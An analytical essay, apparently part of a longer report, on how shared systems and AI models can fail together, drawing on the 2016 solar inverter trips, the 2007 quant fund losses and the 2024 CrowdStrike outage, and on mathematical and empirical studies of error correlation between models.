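On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned through mountains east of Los Angeles and caused 15 faults, or short circuits, on high-voltage power lines. Automatic switches isolated the faults in a fraction of a second, as they normally do. But after one of the faults, solar plants over a wide area cut their output by about 1,200 megawatts, according to *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*, an article from ESIG, an association of grid engineers. NERC, the North American standards body, investigated with its western regional counterpart and published the analysis as the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

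ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* describes two ways the inverters stopped. A short circuit briefly distorts the wave of alternating current. Some inverters calculated the frequency almost instantly from the distorted wave, got a false value and shut down. Others correctly measured a voltage outside the range of 90 to 110 per cent of normal, and their settings required them to stop feeding power when that happened.

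The false readings were a shared vulnerability, since the same disturbance caused the same measurement method to fail at many sites. The inverters that cut out because of voltage were operating as their owners or manufacturers had configured them, which makes the cut-outs a shared reaction. A single event can involve both, and fixing only the false readings would have left part of the problem in place.

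NERC gathered data from 26 large solar plants with inverters from ten manufacturers, according to the slides in its *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). The reported reasons for shutting down included low frequency, low voltage, high voltage and excess direct current. Despite their different suppliers and fault codes, the plants shut down together. They seem to have shared a design assumption that an inverter should stop at once when the grid looks abnormal, which is safe for one plant but dangerous when thousands of megawatts depend on it.

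More varied inverters would have reduced the loss, because those that waited longer before acting on a reading would have kept running. If all of them had waited, the loss would have been smaller still. When engineers know which behaviour is right, giving it to every machine is better than having a mixture. Variety is more useful when nobody can tell in advance which design will fail, as is often true of AI models. In California the engineers learned from the accident and NERC issued an alert about inverter settings, but these corrections did not end the losses. About 900 megawatts of solar power dropped out after the Canyon 2 fire in October 2017, as NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes. Line faults caused two more such events in April and May 2018.

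### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The hedge funds that lost money in the week of 6 August 2007 shared neither software nor a supplier. They were quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, and each kept its models secret. Many used a long/short strategy, in which a fund buys shares that its model rates as cheap and sells borrowed shares that the model rates as expensive, so that it can profit whether the whole market rises or falls. The expected gain on each trade is small, so many such funds borrow heavily to enlarge it.

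Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed a week of that month from a hedge-fund database and a simulation of one quantitative long/short strategy. In their account, one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Closing a long/short portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the shares it borrowed and sold. These trades lowered the prices of shares that other quantitative funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against, so funds with similar portfolios lost money on both. Those that had borrowed heavily then had to cut their own positions, which moved prices further against the remaining funds.

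In the later version of the paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used market data to identify two waves of forced closing of positions. A small one lasted 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August, and a larger one ran from the market's opening on 6 August until one o'clock. From 8 August, they argue, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew their money, leaving fewer traders to absorb the next sale. They detected all this using simulated portfolios based on five standard measures for valuing shares, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its market price. The episode was visible even in these simple portfolios, which suggests that the secret models had a good deal in common with textbook ones.

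No reliable total exists for the losses because hedge funds keep their positions and daily results private. Khandani and Lo call the losses unprecedented for funds of this type. They inferred their explanation and describe it as a hypothesis. They could not observe the fund that sold first and do not name it.

If the funds had held less similar portfolios, the first sale would have hurt fewer of them. A rule about models could easily have missed the similarity, because a lineage register would have listed a different, privately built model at each fund, with no common ancestor. The models also did not necessarily give the orders to sell. Lenders and risk managers did that in response to losses, and a fund with a highly original model would have faced the same demands if its portfolio overlapped with the others. Supervisors trying to prevent a repeat would have learned more from comparing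 portfolios, and could have limited the damage by restricting how much the funds borrowed.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs in the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update to help Falcon recognise new methods of attack. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that the update involved 21 input fields, while the installed software expected 20. The mismatch crashed Windows on computers that received the update.

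The faulty file was in circulation for 78 minutes. It affected only Windows computers that had a recent version of the software and were online during that time (The Hacker News, *CrowdStrike Explains Friday Incident Crashing Millions of Windows Devices*, 2024). It still disabled nearly 8.5 million devices at airlines, banks, hospitals, police departments and emergency call centres (Nadeau, *Recent CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). In Britain, a records system used by more than half of family doctors' practices went down (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, 2024). Recovery took days, with about 99 per cent of Windows sensors online again by the evening of 29 July (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291*, 2024).

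A shared vulnerability caused the customers' outage, so a hospital with a second set of Windows machines running Falcon in another building would have lost both sets.

Apple and Linux computers were unaffected, so organisations with a mixture of systems could still use some of their equipment. The published figures count devices rather than organisations, so it is hard to say how much this helped. It must have depended on what work the unaffected machines could do. If a hospital stored its records on Linux servers but nurses read them on Windows terminals, the nurses would have been unable to see the records even though they were intact. An airline whose check-in desks ran only on Windows would not have been helped by Apple laptops in its marketing department.

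The relevant monoculture was CrowdStrike's software in critical services, not Windows itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that the 8.5 million devices that failed were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and that the effects were wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. A hospital could have protected itself by using another company's security software on half its terminals while keeping Windows on all of them. A cap on CrowdStrike's share of all computers would not have applied, because that share was so small, but a cap on its share of emergency call centres might have.

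CrowdStrike could also have contained the error without any diversity, by sending the update to a small group of machines and waiting an hour before sending it to the rest. An AI developer that replaces a hosted model for every customer on the same morning creates a similar risk. Requiring developers to release changes in stages would reduce that risk and cost much less than making each customer maintain a second model. But it would do little about a weakness already present in a model that everyone has used for a year.

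### The outages of November 2026

The four cases have identifiable mechanisms, but observers of a more recent cluster had only the timing as evidence of a connection. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven American disruptions in seven days. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) did the next day.

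The organisations gave separate explanations for the outages, though many people suspected a single cause and some suspected AI. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the failure. JPMorgan cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

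A cluster like this is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. Suppose that a thousand organisations are large enough for an outage to make national news, and that each has one every four years. If the outages are independent, there will be about five a week on average, and seven or more in roughly one week in five. Journalists also look harder for outages after a dramatic one, so they add failures to the story that they would otherwise have ignored, such as one at a hotel company's website. The November outages may still have been related, but an investigator needs evidence of a mechanism, such as the frequency setting in Germany or the faulty file in the CrowdStrike case, before attributing them to a shared system.

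The outages may have been more loosely connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to security patches for PHP, a programming language in which AI had recently helped to find serious flaws. If other organisations were also rushing to install patches, AI could have raised the number of outages even if no two of them used the same model. Model diversity would not prevent that, because organisations with different systems would still be rushing to patch. Customers of JPMorgan or Microsoft faced ordinary supplier outages, and an independent second provider would have helped them.

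### What the record leaves out

These four cases cannot show how dangerous uniformity is, because they are famous for many systems acting together. To estimate the added risk, a researcher would also need to count the uniform systems that ran for decades without trouble and the varied ones that failed anyway. Nobody has those counts for critical sectors.

Near misses are mostly absent from the record too, which makes uniformity look safer than it is. The German hazard is on record only because engineers calculated what would happen at a frequency the grid had not reached in normal operation. If seven banks' tools misread the same forged document and a clerk at each bank noticed, each bank would correct its own file and no one would learn that the tools had failed together.

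The record also omits the accidents that standardisation prevented, which makes uniformity look more dangerous. The old German rule may have saved people from touching live wires, but there is no count of any electrocutions it prevented. CrowdStrike's ability to update millions of computers within minutes spread its error, but it also lets the company block a new attack for all its customers before most of them have heard of it. A fair comparison would weigh those prevented attacks against the failure of July 2024.

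The lack of a documented AI case is similarly hard to interpret. Banks and grid operators have used machine learning for years without a known collapse of this kind, which is somewhat reassuring. But most financial firms still give AI little authority to act alone, so the conditions for the worst shared reactions have hardly existed. Correlated errors could also have built up slowly already, as with the restaurant loans in the earlier example, without anyone tracing them to a base model.

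## Mathematical models of when diversity makes a system safer

The historical record is too limited to measure how much risk uniformity adds, but researchers can estimate it with mathematical models. A researcher can give ten imaginary banks one shared AI model or ten separate ones, hold everything else fixed and calculate the difference in risk. The result depends heavily on how often the researcher assumes the separate AI models err together.

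### How correlation limits the gain from more models

Suppose a grid operator averages N forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand, each from a different model. Each model's error is zero on average and has variance s², the average of its square. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. To get the variance of the averaged forecast, add the N variances to the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, which average r s², and divide by N²:

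[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

The term (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero as the operator adds models, which leaves r s². This is the risk floor, the part of the combined error that more models cannot remove because the models err together. If r is 0.5, a thousand models still leave about half the variance of a single one.

The formula also gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would provide the same protection. The average of independent models has variance s² divided by their number, so the effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r). Ten models protect as well as 5.3 independent ones if r is 0.1, 1.8 if r is 0.5 and 1.1 if r is 0.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many models are added.

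In the example of the ten banks, seven tools share a base model. Suppose each of the other three has its own, and errors correlate at 0.8 between tools with the same base and at 0.2 between all other pairs. (These values are invented, and real ones have to come from tests.) The average correlation is 0.48, so the ten tools are worth 1.9 independent ones. If a 50 per cent cap made two of the seven banks switch to tools with new base models, the average would fall to 0.33 and the effective number of independent tools would rise to 2.5. A supervisor who counted base models would see an increase from four to six. Even with ten separate bases, the remaining correlation of 0.2 would limit the effective number to 3.6.

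The same arithmetic applies to errors that add up across firms. If three neighbouring grid operators each have a typical forecast error of 300 megawatts, their combined error is typically about 520 megawatts when the errors are unrelated and 900 when they are identical. The combined error is smaller when the errors are unrelated because an operator with surplus power can lend it to a neighbour that is short, which can't happen when all three are short at once.

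### Ten banks that can fail together

An average describes ordinary errors, which partly cancel. Regulators worry more about the rare occasions when many institutions fail at once, and to assess that risk they need to count failures. If two models each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability p² + r p(1 − p). When p is 4 per cent, both fail 0.16 per cent of the time if their failures are independent and 1.3 per cent of the time if r is 0.3, about eight times as often.

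Suppose all ten banks use one model that fails in 2 per cent of years. They then switch to ten independent models that each fail in 4 per cent of years, but there is also a small chance of an event that brings down all ten.

| Arrangement | Expected bank failures per year | Chance that five or more banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, failing 2% of the time | 0.2 | 2% |
| Ten independent models, each failing 4% of the time | 0.4 | About 0.002% |
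| The same ten models, plus a 1% chance of a common failure | About 0.5 | About 1% |

With independent models, at least one bank has a failure in about a third of years, but half the sector almost never fails at once. The 1 per cent chance of a common failure restores half of the original danger, and the sector still has the less reliable models.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are than scattered ones. Suppose a bank that fails alone does one unit of harm to society, and each failure does m units when most banks fail together. The average harm is then 0.2m units a year with the shared model and 0.4 with independent models, so diversity reduces average harm if m is above 2. With the common failure included, m has to be above 4. If the common failure is as likely as a failure of the shared model, at 2 per cent, diversity never reduces average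 harm.

The value of m varies by service. When one bank's payment system stops, shoppers can use another bank's card. If ten stop, many shoppers cannot buy food, so m could be far above 4. If ten banks wrongly reject some good borrowers, the total harm may be close to ten times the harm from one bank, so m would be near 1.

Average correlation can also be a poor guide to the danger. The 1 per cent common failure produces a correlation of only about 0.19 between any two banks' failures, yet it makes the failure of five or more banks over 400 times as likely. The same correlation could arise without a single event that stops every bank, if conditions raised and lowered all the banks' failure rates together from year to year. In one standard model of that pattern, the beta-binomial distribution, all ten banks fail about once in 10,000 years, compared with about once in 100 years with the common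 failure. A regulator who set a ceiling on average correlation would treat these two sectors as equally safe.

### Safer firms in a riskier sector

A firm can reduce its own risk by diversifying internally, but if its rivals do the same, they all become more alike. Wagner showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010) that such diversification can lower each bank's chance of failure while making it more likely that all of them fail together.

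*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) gives explicit formulas for the model. Two banks each own one asset. The assets' values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. If d is a tenth of s, each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is d²/s², or 1 per cent.

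If the banks swap half their assets, each fails with probability 2 per cent, but their portfolios are identical, so they always fail together. The chance of a joint failure doubles to 2 per cent, even though the expected number of failures drops from 0.2 to 0.04. If they swap only a quarter, each fails with probability 2.7 per cent and both fail with probability 1.3 per cent, so they get most of the individual protection without becoming fully alike. Wagner concludes that full diversification is undesirable when a systemic crisis has costs of its own, and that the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

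Cadenas and colleagues accept the calculation but argue that its implications depend on how regulators measure risk. Banks and supervisors often use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, chosen probability. Under that measure, diversification lowers each bank's risk in most of the cases they examine, and it does not raise the two banks' combined risk. A regulator who relied on value at risk would therefore require diversified banks to hold less capital, whereas Wagner's argument supports requiring more.

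They are right that a swap does not change the two banks' combined holdings, so the chance that these fall below 2d is 2 per cent both before and after an equal swap. But the combined total does not capture the problem that Wagner raised. Before the swap, when one bank had a bad year, the other could usually keep lending and take on its customers, but afterwards it could not. Value at risk is therefore a reasonable measure if m is close to 1 and misleading if m is large.

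Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied the same conflict for a regulator who gives extra weight to multiple failures. The way each bank prefers to spread its own assets can differ from the spread across banks that best protects the system. Making individual banks safer may endanger the whole financial system, according to the Harvard Gazette's summary of the work, *A plan for better banking* (2011).

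Banks can avoid much of this conflict by diversifying in different ways. Suppose each bank runs two AI models and fails only if both do, and that every model fails independently 4 per cent of the time. Each bank fails 0.16 per cent of the time. If two banks run the same pair of models, they also fail together 0.16 per cent of the time. If they run entirely different pairs, they fail together about 0.0003 per cent of the time, and each bank's own failure rate stays the same. A rule that required a second model inside each firm would do far more for the sector if it also led firms to choose different pairs, though the market would have to supply four good models instead of two.

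Banks may not choose different pairs unless someone gives them a reason to. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* cites research suggesting that banks even have an incentive to take correlated risks, because governments are likely to bail them out if they fail together.

### Insurers with one to four risk models

Catastrophe insurers provide a more realistic test because they already estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and floods with models bought from a few vendors. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reports surveys by Bermuda's regulator that found growing dependence on single models. In 2011, 39 per cent of responding firms used one vendor's model and 21 per cent used three. By 2017, 59 per cent used one and none used three. The paper attributes part of the concentration in Europe to Solvency II,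 the EU's insurance rules, which require certified risk models. This requirement was meant to improve each model, but it may have reduced the number in use.

The researchers simulated insurers that collect premiums, hold capital, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and go bankrupt if they cannot pay claims. They divided the simulated world into four regions and created four risk models of equal average accuracy, each of which underestimated the danger in a different region. In one setting, every firm used the same model. In the others, they divided the firms among two, three or four models. They ran each setting 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months each, and used the same catastrophes in every setting so that only the number of models differed.

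The published version of *A simulation of the insurance industry* gives these average changes relative to the setting with one model:

| Risk models in use | Insurers in business | Insurers' spare capital | Risks left uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | +18% | +36% | −25% |
| Three | +22% | +48% | −40% |
| Four | +21% | +55% | −50% |

The average number of insurers rose from 54 with one model to about 66 with several, while premiums rose by less than 1 per cent. Adding a second model produced most of the increase in insurers. Adding a third and fourth mainly helped firms hold more spare capital and cover more risks.

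Diversity had its largest effect on clustered failures. The runs with one model contained 4,212 events in which more than a tenth of firms went bankrupt, while those with four models contained 1,561, about 63 per cent fewer. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed because, as in the ten-bank example, diversity mostly broke up large groups of failures without preventing small ones.

Reinsurance partly substituted for diversity. Without reinsurers, the number of large events fell more steeply as models were added, from 4,385 with one model to 1,229 with four. With two or more models, reinsurance made large events more common, because a reinsurer's failure could bring down an insurer.

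Heinrich and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider rewarding model diversity. Their simulation is good evidence that diversity can have a strong effect, but they tested it under nearly ideal conditions. The four models were equally accurate, and each had different blind spots. If all four vendors underestimated how a warmer climate would affect hurricanes, a fourth model would protect insurers much less. The simulation also left out the costs of building and certifying the extra models.

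### When a more accurate shared algorithm lowers quality

Uniformity can also do harm when nothing fails. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, described earlier, two employers who adopt a more accurate shared algorithm can both hire worse people, because they no longer use independent rankings. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, an employer that hires second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

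The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and one plausible set of assumptions, two employers who share the algorithm get about 4 per cent less value than if both had used human evaluators. With three employers and four candidates, each employer gets a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing does no harm under Plackett–Luce, a common statistical model of ranking. With 15 candidates and one type of random error, an employer does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion.

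Losses can be larger if some hires cost more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases in which the total value turns from positive to negative. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that self-interested choices achieve at least half the best possible value, but they assumed that no candidate has negative value, which excludes such cases.

The proof compares firms' actual choices with the best coordinated plan. Some of the people firms would hire under the plan have already been hired by other firms, so the group still gets their value. The rest are still available, and a firm could do at least as well as the plan, on average, by switching to the advice it would have used there. Since each firm has already made its own best choice, the group loses at most half of the plan's total value.

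The guarantee weakens as advice becomes more likely to rank pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and the possible loss is unlimited if that bias is unlimited. A base model with a blind spot could have such a bias in the cases it misjudges.

### The case against worrying about monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan give the fullest defence of monoculture. Raghavan also helped to start the debate, as a co-author of the 2021 paper on the two employers. He and Hedden consider three objections, mainly as they apply to hiring.

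One objection to a single shared algorithm is that it shuts the same people out everywhere. One reply is that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work either way. Under a shared ranking, a candidate whom one firm rejects can still be hired by another, because the next firm hires the runner-up. Using many algorithms can also shut out a strong candidate. Someone whom 90 algorithms all rank second gets no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

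Diversity may still change who is left out, which matters more if one algorithm is biased against a particular group. Hedden and Raghavan show that whether diversity helps depends on what one assumes about the bias. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture of algorithms might not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one algorithm.

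The objection about agency is that a single algorithm might leave people no way to improve their chances or, conversely, that it might give them one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan think neither version clearly favours diversity. Sending more applications helps a candidate more when firms use different algorithms, but wealthier people can usually send more. Even when there are several algorithms, a candidate may find it worthwhile to game just one.

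Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously, since several independent judgements contain more information than one. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which the chance that a diverse market hires only the best candidates approaches certainty as the number of firms grows, if extreme errors are rare enough. They reply that this result requires independent errors, which are implausible when algorithms learn from overlapping data. Firms that can profit from new information also have a reason to look for it, which limits how bad a stable monoculture can become.

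Their strongest reply is that a single algorithm can be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several algorithms, for instance by averaging their scores. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's value. Firms made the best hires when they shared an ensemble that averaged all their estimates. They did almost as well with separate algorithms, where each firm used only its own estimate, and worst when they all shared a single ordinary algorithm.

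A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar options and never learn that it has underrated others. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms learned more than a single ordinary algorithm of the same quality did. An ensemble that pooled all the initial information again made better choices than the separate algorithms and learned about as much. They concede that such an ensemble may be impractical because someone must first collect the data and build all the component algorithms.

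### Whether the argument carries over from hiring

The reply about exclusion depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan expect this to be roughly true of lending, because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. That is reasonable in a normal year, but in a credit crunch the amount of lending changes. If ten banks each lend to anyone above a fixed score and their shared model marks down every shop owner, all ten refuse the shop owners who fall below that score, and none lends to the next-best applicant instead. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that more people succeed under diverse algorithms when firms accept everyone above a fixed threshold. They set this case aside because it implies that diversity creates jobs, but the equivalent assumption, that diversity increases the number of loans, is realistic during a panic.

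An outage resembles hiring even less. When one employer hires a candidate, the others must choose someone else, so even identical algorithms produce different hires. But when one bank's server stops, that does nothing to keep another's running. Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, and agree that monoculture would exclude more people there. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work and do not analyse outages or market crashes.

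In this model of hiring, success is the total or average value of the people hired, so ten bad hires count as exactly ten times one bad hire. In the notation of the ten-bank example, m is 1. At that value, the shared model is better than ten independent models that are each twice as likely to fail. The case for diversity in payments or electricity depends on m being much larger, and a model of hiring cannot establish whether it is.

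The ensemble argument carries over better than the argument about exclusion. Suppose all ten banks use a majority vote of the ten independent models, and a tie counts as a failure. The vote fails about 0.002 per cent of the time. This is the same as the chance that five or more of the separate models fail together, but the vote also almost eliminates scattered failures. If the models also have a 1 per cent chance of a common failure, it affects the ensemble and the separate models alike. For accidental errors and for attacks that work on only a few models, the shared ensemble is at least as good by this measure, although all ten banks go down when it fails.

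Whether the ensemble protects against an outage depends on where it runs. If one company hosts it on one set of servers, ten good models can all go down at once. Ten banks that each ran their own copy would avoid that, but they would have to run 100 models between them.

For market reactions, sharing an ensemble neither helps nor hurts as long as funds trade in proportion to their forecasts. When ten funds each follow their own model, their total mistaken selling is the sum of the ten errors. When they all follow the average of the ten models, each fund makes the average error, so the total is the same. As with Wagner's two banks, sharing redistributes the errors without changing their total. But if funds sell everything once a forecast crosses some threshold, a shared ensemble makes all ten sell at the same moment, while separate models would cross the threshold at different times.

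An ensemble also needs different models to combine. If seven of its ten components come from one base model, it has the same risk floor as a market that uses those ten tools separately. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt that each firm must use a different model, but not that the sector needs different models.

### How much independence one dataset can provide

Vendors might try to produce different models cheaply by training several on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the limits of this approach in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. For models that make yes-or-no decisions, they ask how often k models that are each accurate overall will all misclassify the same input.

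Whether another model would avoid an error depends on the source of the error. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values, and some errors result from an unlucky draw. A model trained with new random choices can get those cases right. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some learning methods, the chance that all the models get the same case wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows. The methods must be accurate on that case and, when the random choices are held fixed, must give nearly the same answers whichever sample of data they learn from.

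Other errors come from the training data. Suppose that one in 1,000 loan applicants belongs to a group of good borrowers with unusual finances, and that a training set contains 1,000 past applicants. The chance that the set includes nobody from the group is 37 per cent. Every model trained on that set may then reject these people, since none has any evidence about them. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent, and with 7,000 to 0.09 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this need for more data. They write that running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

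A vendor with a fixed amount of data can reduce joint errors, where two models are wrong on the same case, by training each model on a separate half. Under certain conditions, this gives a lower guaranteed limit on joint error than training one model on all the data and using it twice, even though each model may be less accurate on its own. The proof assumes that at least one of the rules the training can choose from classifies every case correctly, which will rarely be true for real credit data.

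A shared base model creates a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues show that, when the quality of the base varies, independently fine-tuned models are more likely to fail together if they share one base than if each has its own. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of having a blind spot for some type of document. Models fine-tuned from a base with the blind spot misread the document half the time, and models fine-tuned from a sound base misread it 1 per cent of the time. If five models share one base, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that all of them misread it. If each has a separate base with independent flaws, the chance is about 0.00007 per cent, more than 4,000 times lower. The average error rate of a single model is 5.9 per cent in both cases, so a bank that tested only its own tool could not tell which situation it was in. Fine-tuning again will not generally remove a blind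 spot that comes from the base.

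## Tests of how alike different AI models are

Suppose a supervisor measures the error correlation between two banks' tools by giving both the same 1,000 old loan applications with known outcomes, and each tool misjudges 100. If the errors were independent, the second tool would misjudge about a tenth of the applications that the first got wrong, so they would share about 10 errors. The supervisor counts 60. The error correlation is the excess of joint errors over what independence predicts, divided by the largest excess possible:

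(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

Ten tools that all correlated at this level would protect as well as about 1.7 independent ones.

If the two error rates, p and q, differ, the divisor becomes √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)] and the correlation cannot reach 1. If the second tool misjudged only 20 applications, all of them among the 100 that the first tool misjudged, the correlation would be 0.43, even though the first tool could never catch a mistake by the second. The correlation is also unstable for very accurate tools. If each misjudged only 10 of the 1,000 applications, one extra shared error would raise the correlation by 0.1, so a supervisor would need many thousands of cases to estimate it reliably.

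### Correcting for accuracy

Raw agreement is easier to count but hard to interpret. On yes-or-no questions, two independent tools that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree 82 per cent of the time, because both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy, they agree half the time. To a supervisor who tracked agreement, models would therefore seem more alike as they became more accurate, even if their errors stayed independent.

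Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an older measure that corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong, and expected agreement is the level for independent models with the same accuracy as the two being compared. The two loan tools are both right on 860 applications and both wrong on 60, so k is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56 again. The two measures give the same result when the models are equally accurate.

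The older measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models were. Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the same formula but redefines both terms. For a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. That is the sum, over the options, of the first model's probability times the second's, and CAPA averages it over all questions. Expected agreement is

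P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers coincide if models choose among the wrong options at random. A CAPA of 0 means that two models are as alike as independent models of their accuracy would be.

Suppose the two tools answered 1,000 four-option questions with complete confidence and, as before, shared 60 errors. CAPA would be 0.57 if they chose the same wrong option all 60 times, and 0.46 if they did so 40 times. Whether that difference should matter depends on the kind of failure. If two banks' tools misread the same forged document in different ways, both banks still lose money, so a count of joint errors is the better guide. In a market, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so a measure that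 distinguishes matching errors from differing ones is more useful.

### Errors on questions with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of AI models to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On HELM, run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

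Kim and colleagues then estimated what made two models more alike. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points to the rate at which two models made the same mistake, but the rate rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy 5.0. These results are discouraging for a rule based on supplier diversity, because the accurate models that banks most want to buy tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies sell them.

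Part of the accuracy effect may come from the test questions. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and strong models may choose those. If an official answer is mistaken, all the models that give the correct one will be marked wrong and will appear to share an error.

Tests of behaviour could supplement lineage records. For example, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Such a result would give a supervisor good reason to ask the vendors whether their models share a lineage, though it doesn't prove that they do.

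A smaller experiment more closely resembled the decisions banks make. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings for some of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because all the errors were measured against the same human ratings. If a rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model would seem too generous. The experiment also included a simulated market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20 per cent received none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates.

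Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. Their preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a newer type of architecture might not be enough to make models differ.

These numbers can be compared with the correlation between copies of one model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies do not always make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of separate runs of the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, with 0.83 for a Mistral model and 0.59 for a Llama model. At the average correlation, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

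### Forecasts, and the people who read them

Banks and grid operators often want forecasts, which models cannot get right by recalling a textbook. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each question, the models gave the probability of an event whose outcome was already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The figure barely changed when Spiro dropped the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

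That correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters make unrelated forecasts that average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both will tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors will correlate at 0.86. Measuring the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, not from individuals answering these questions.

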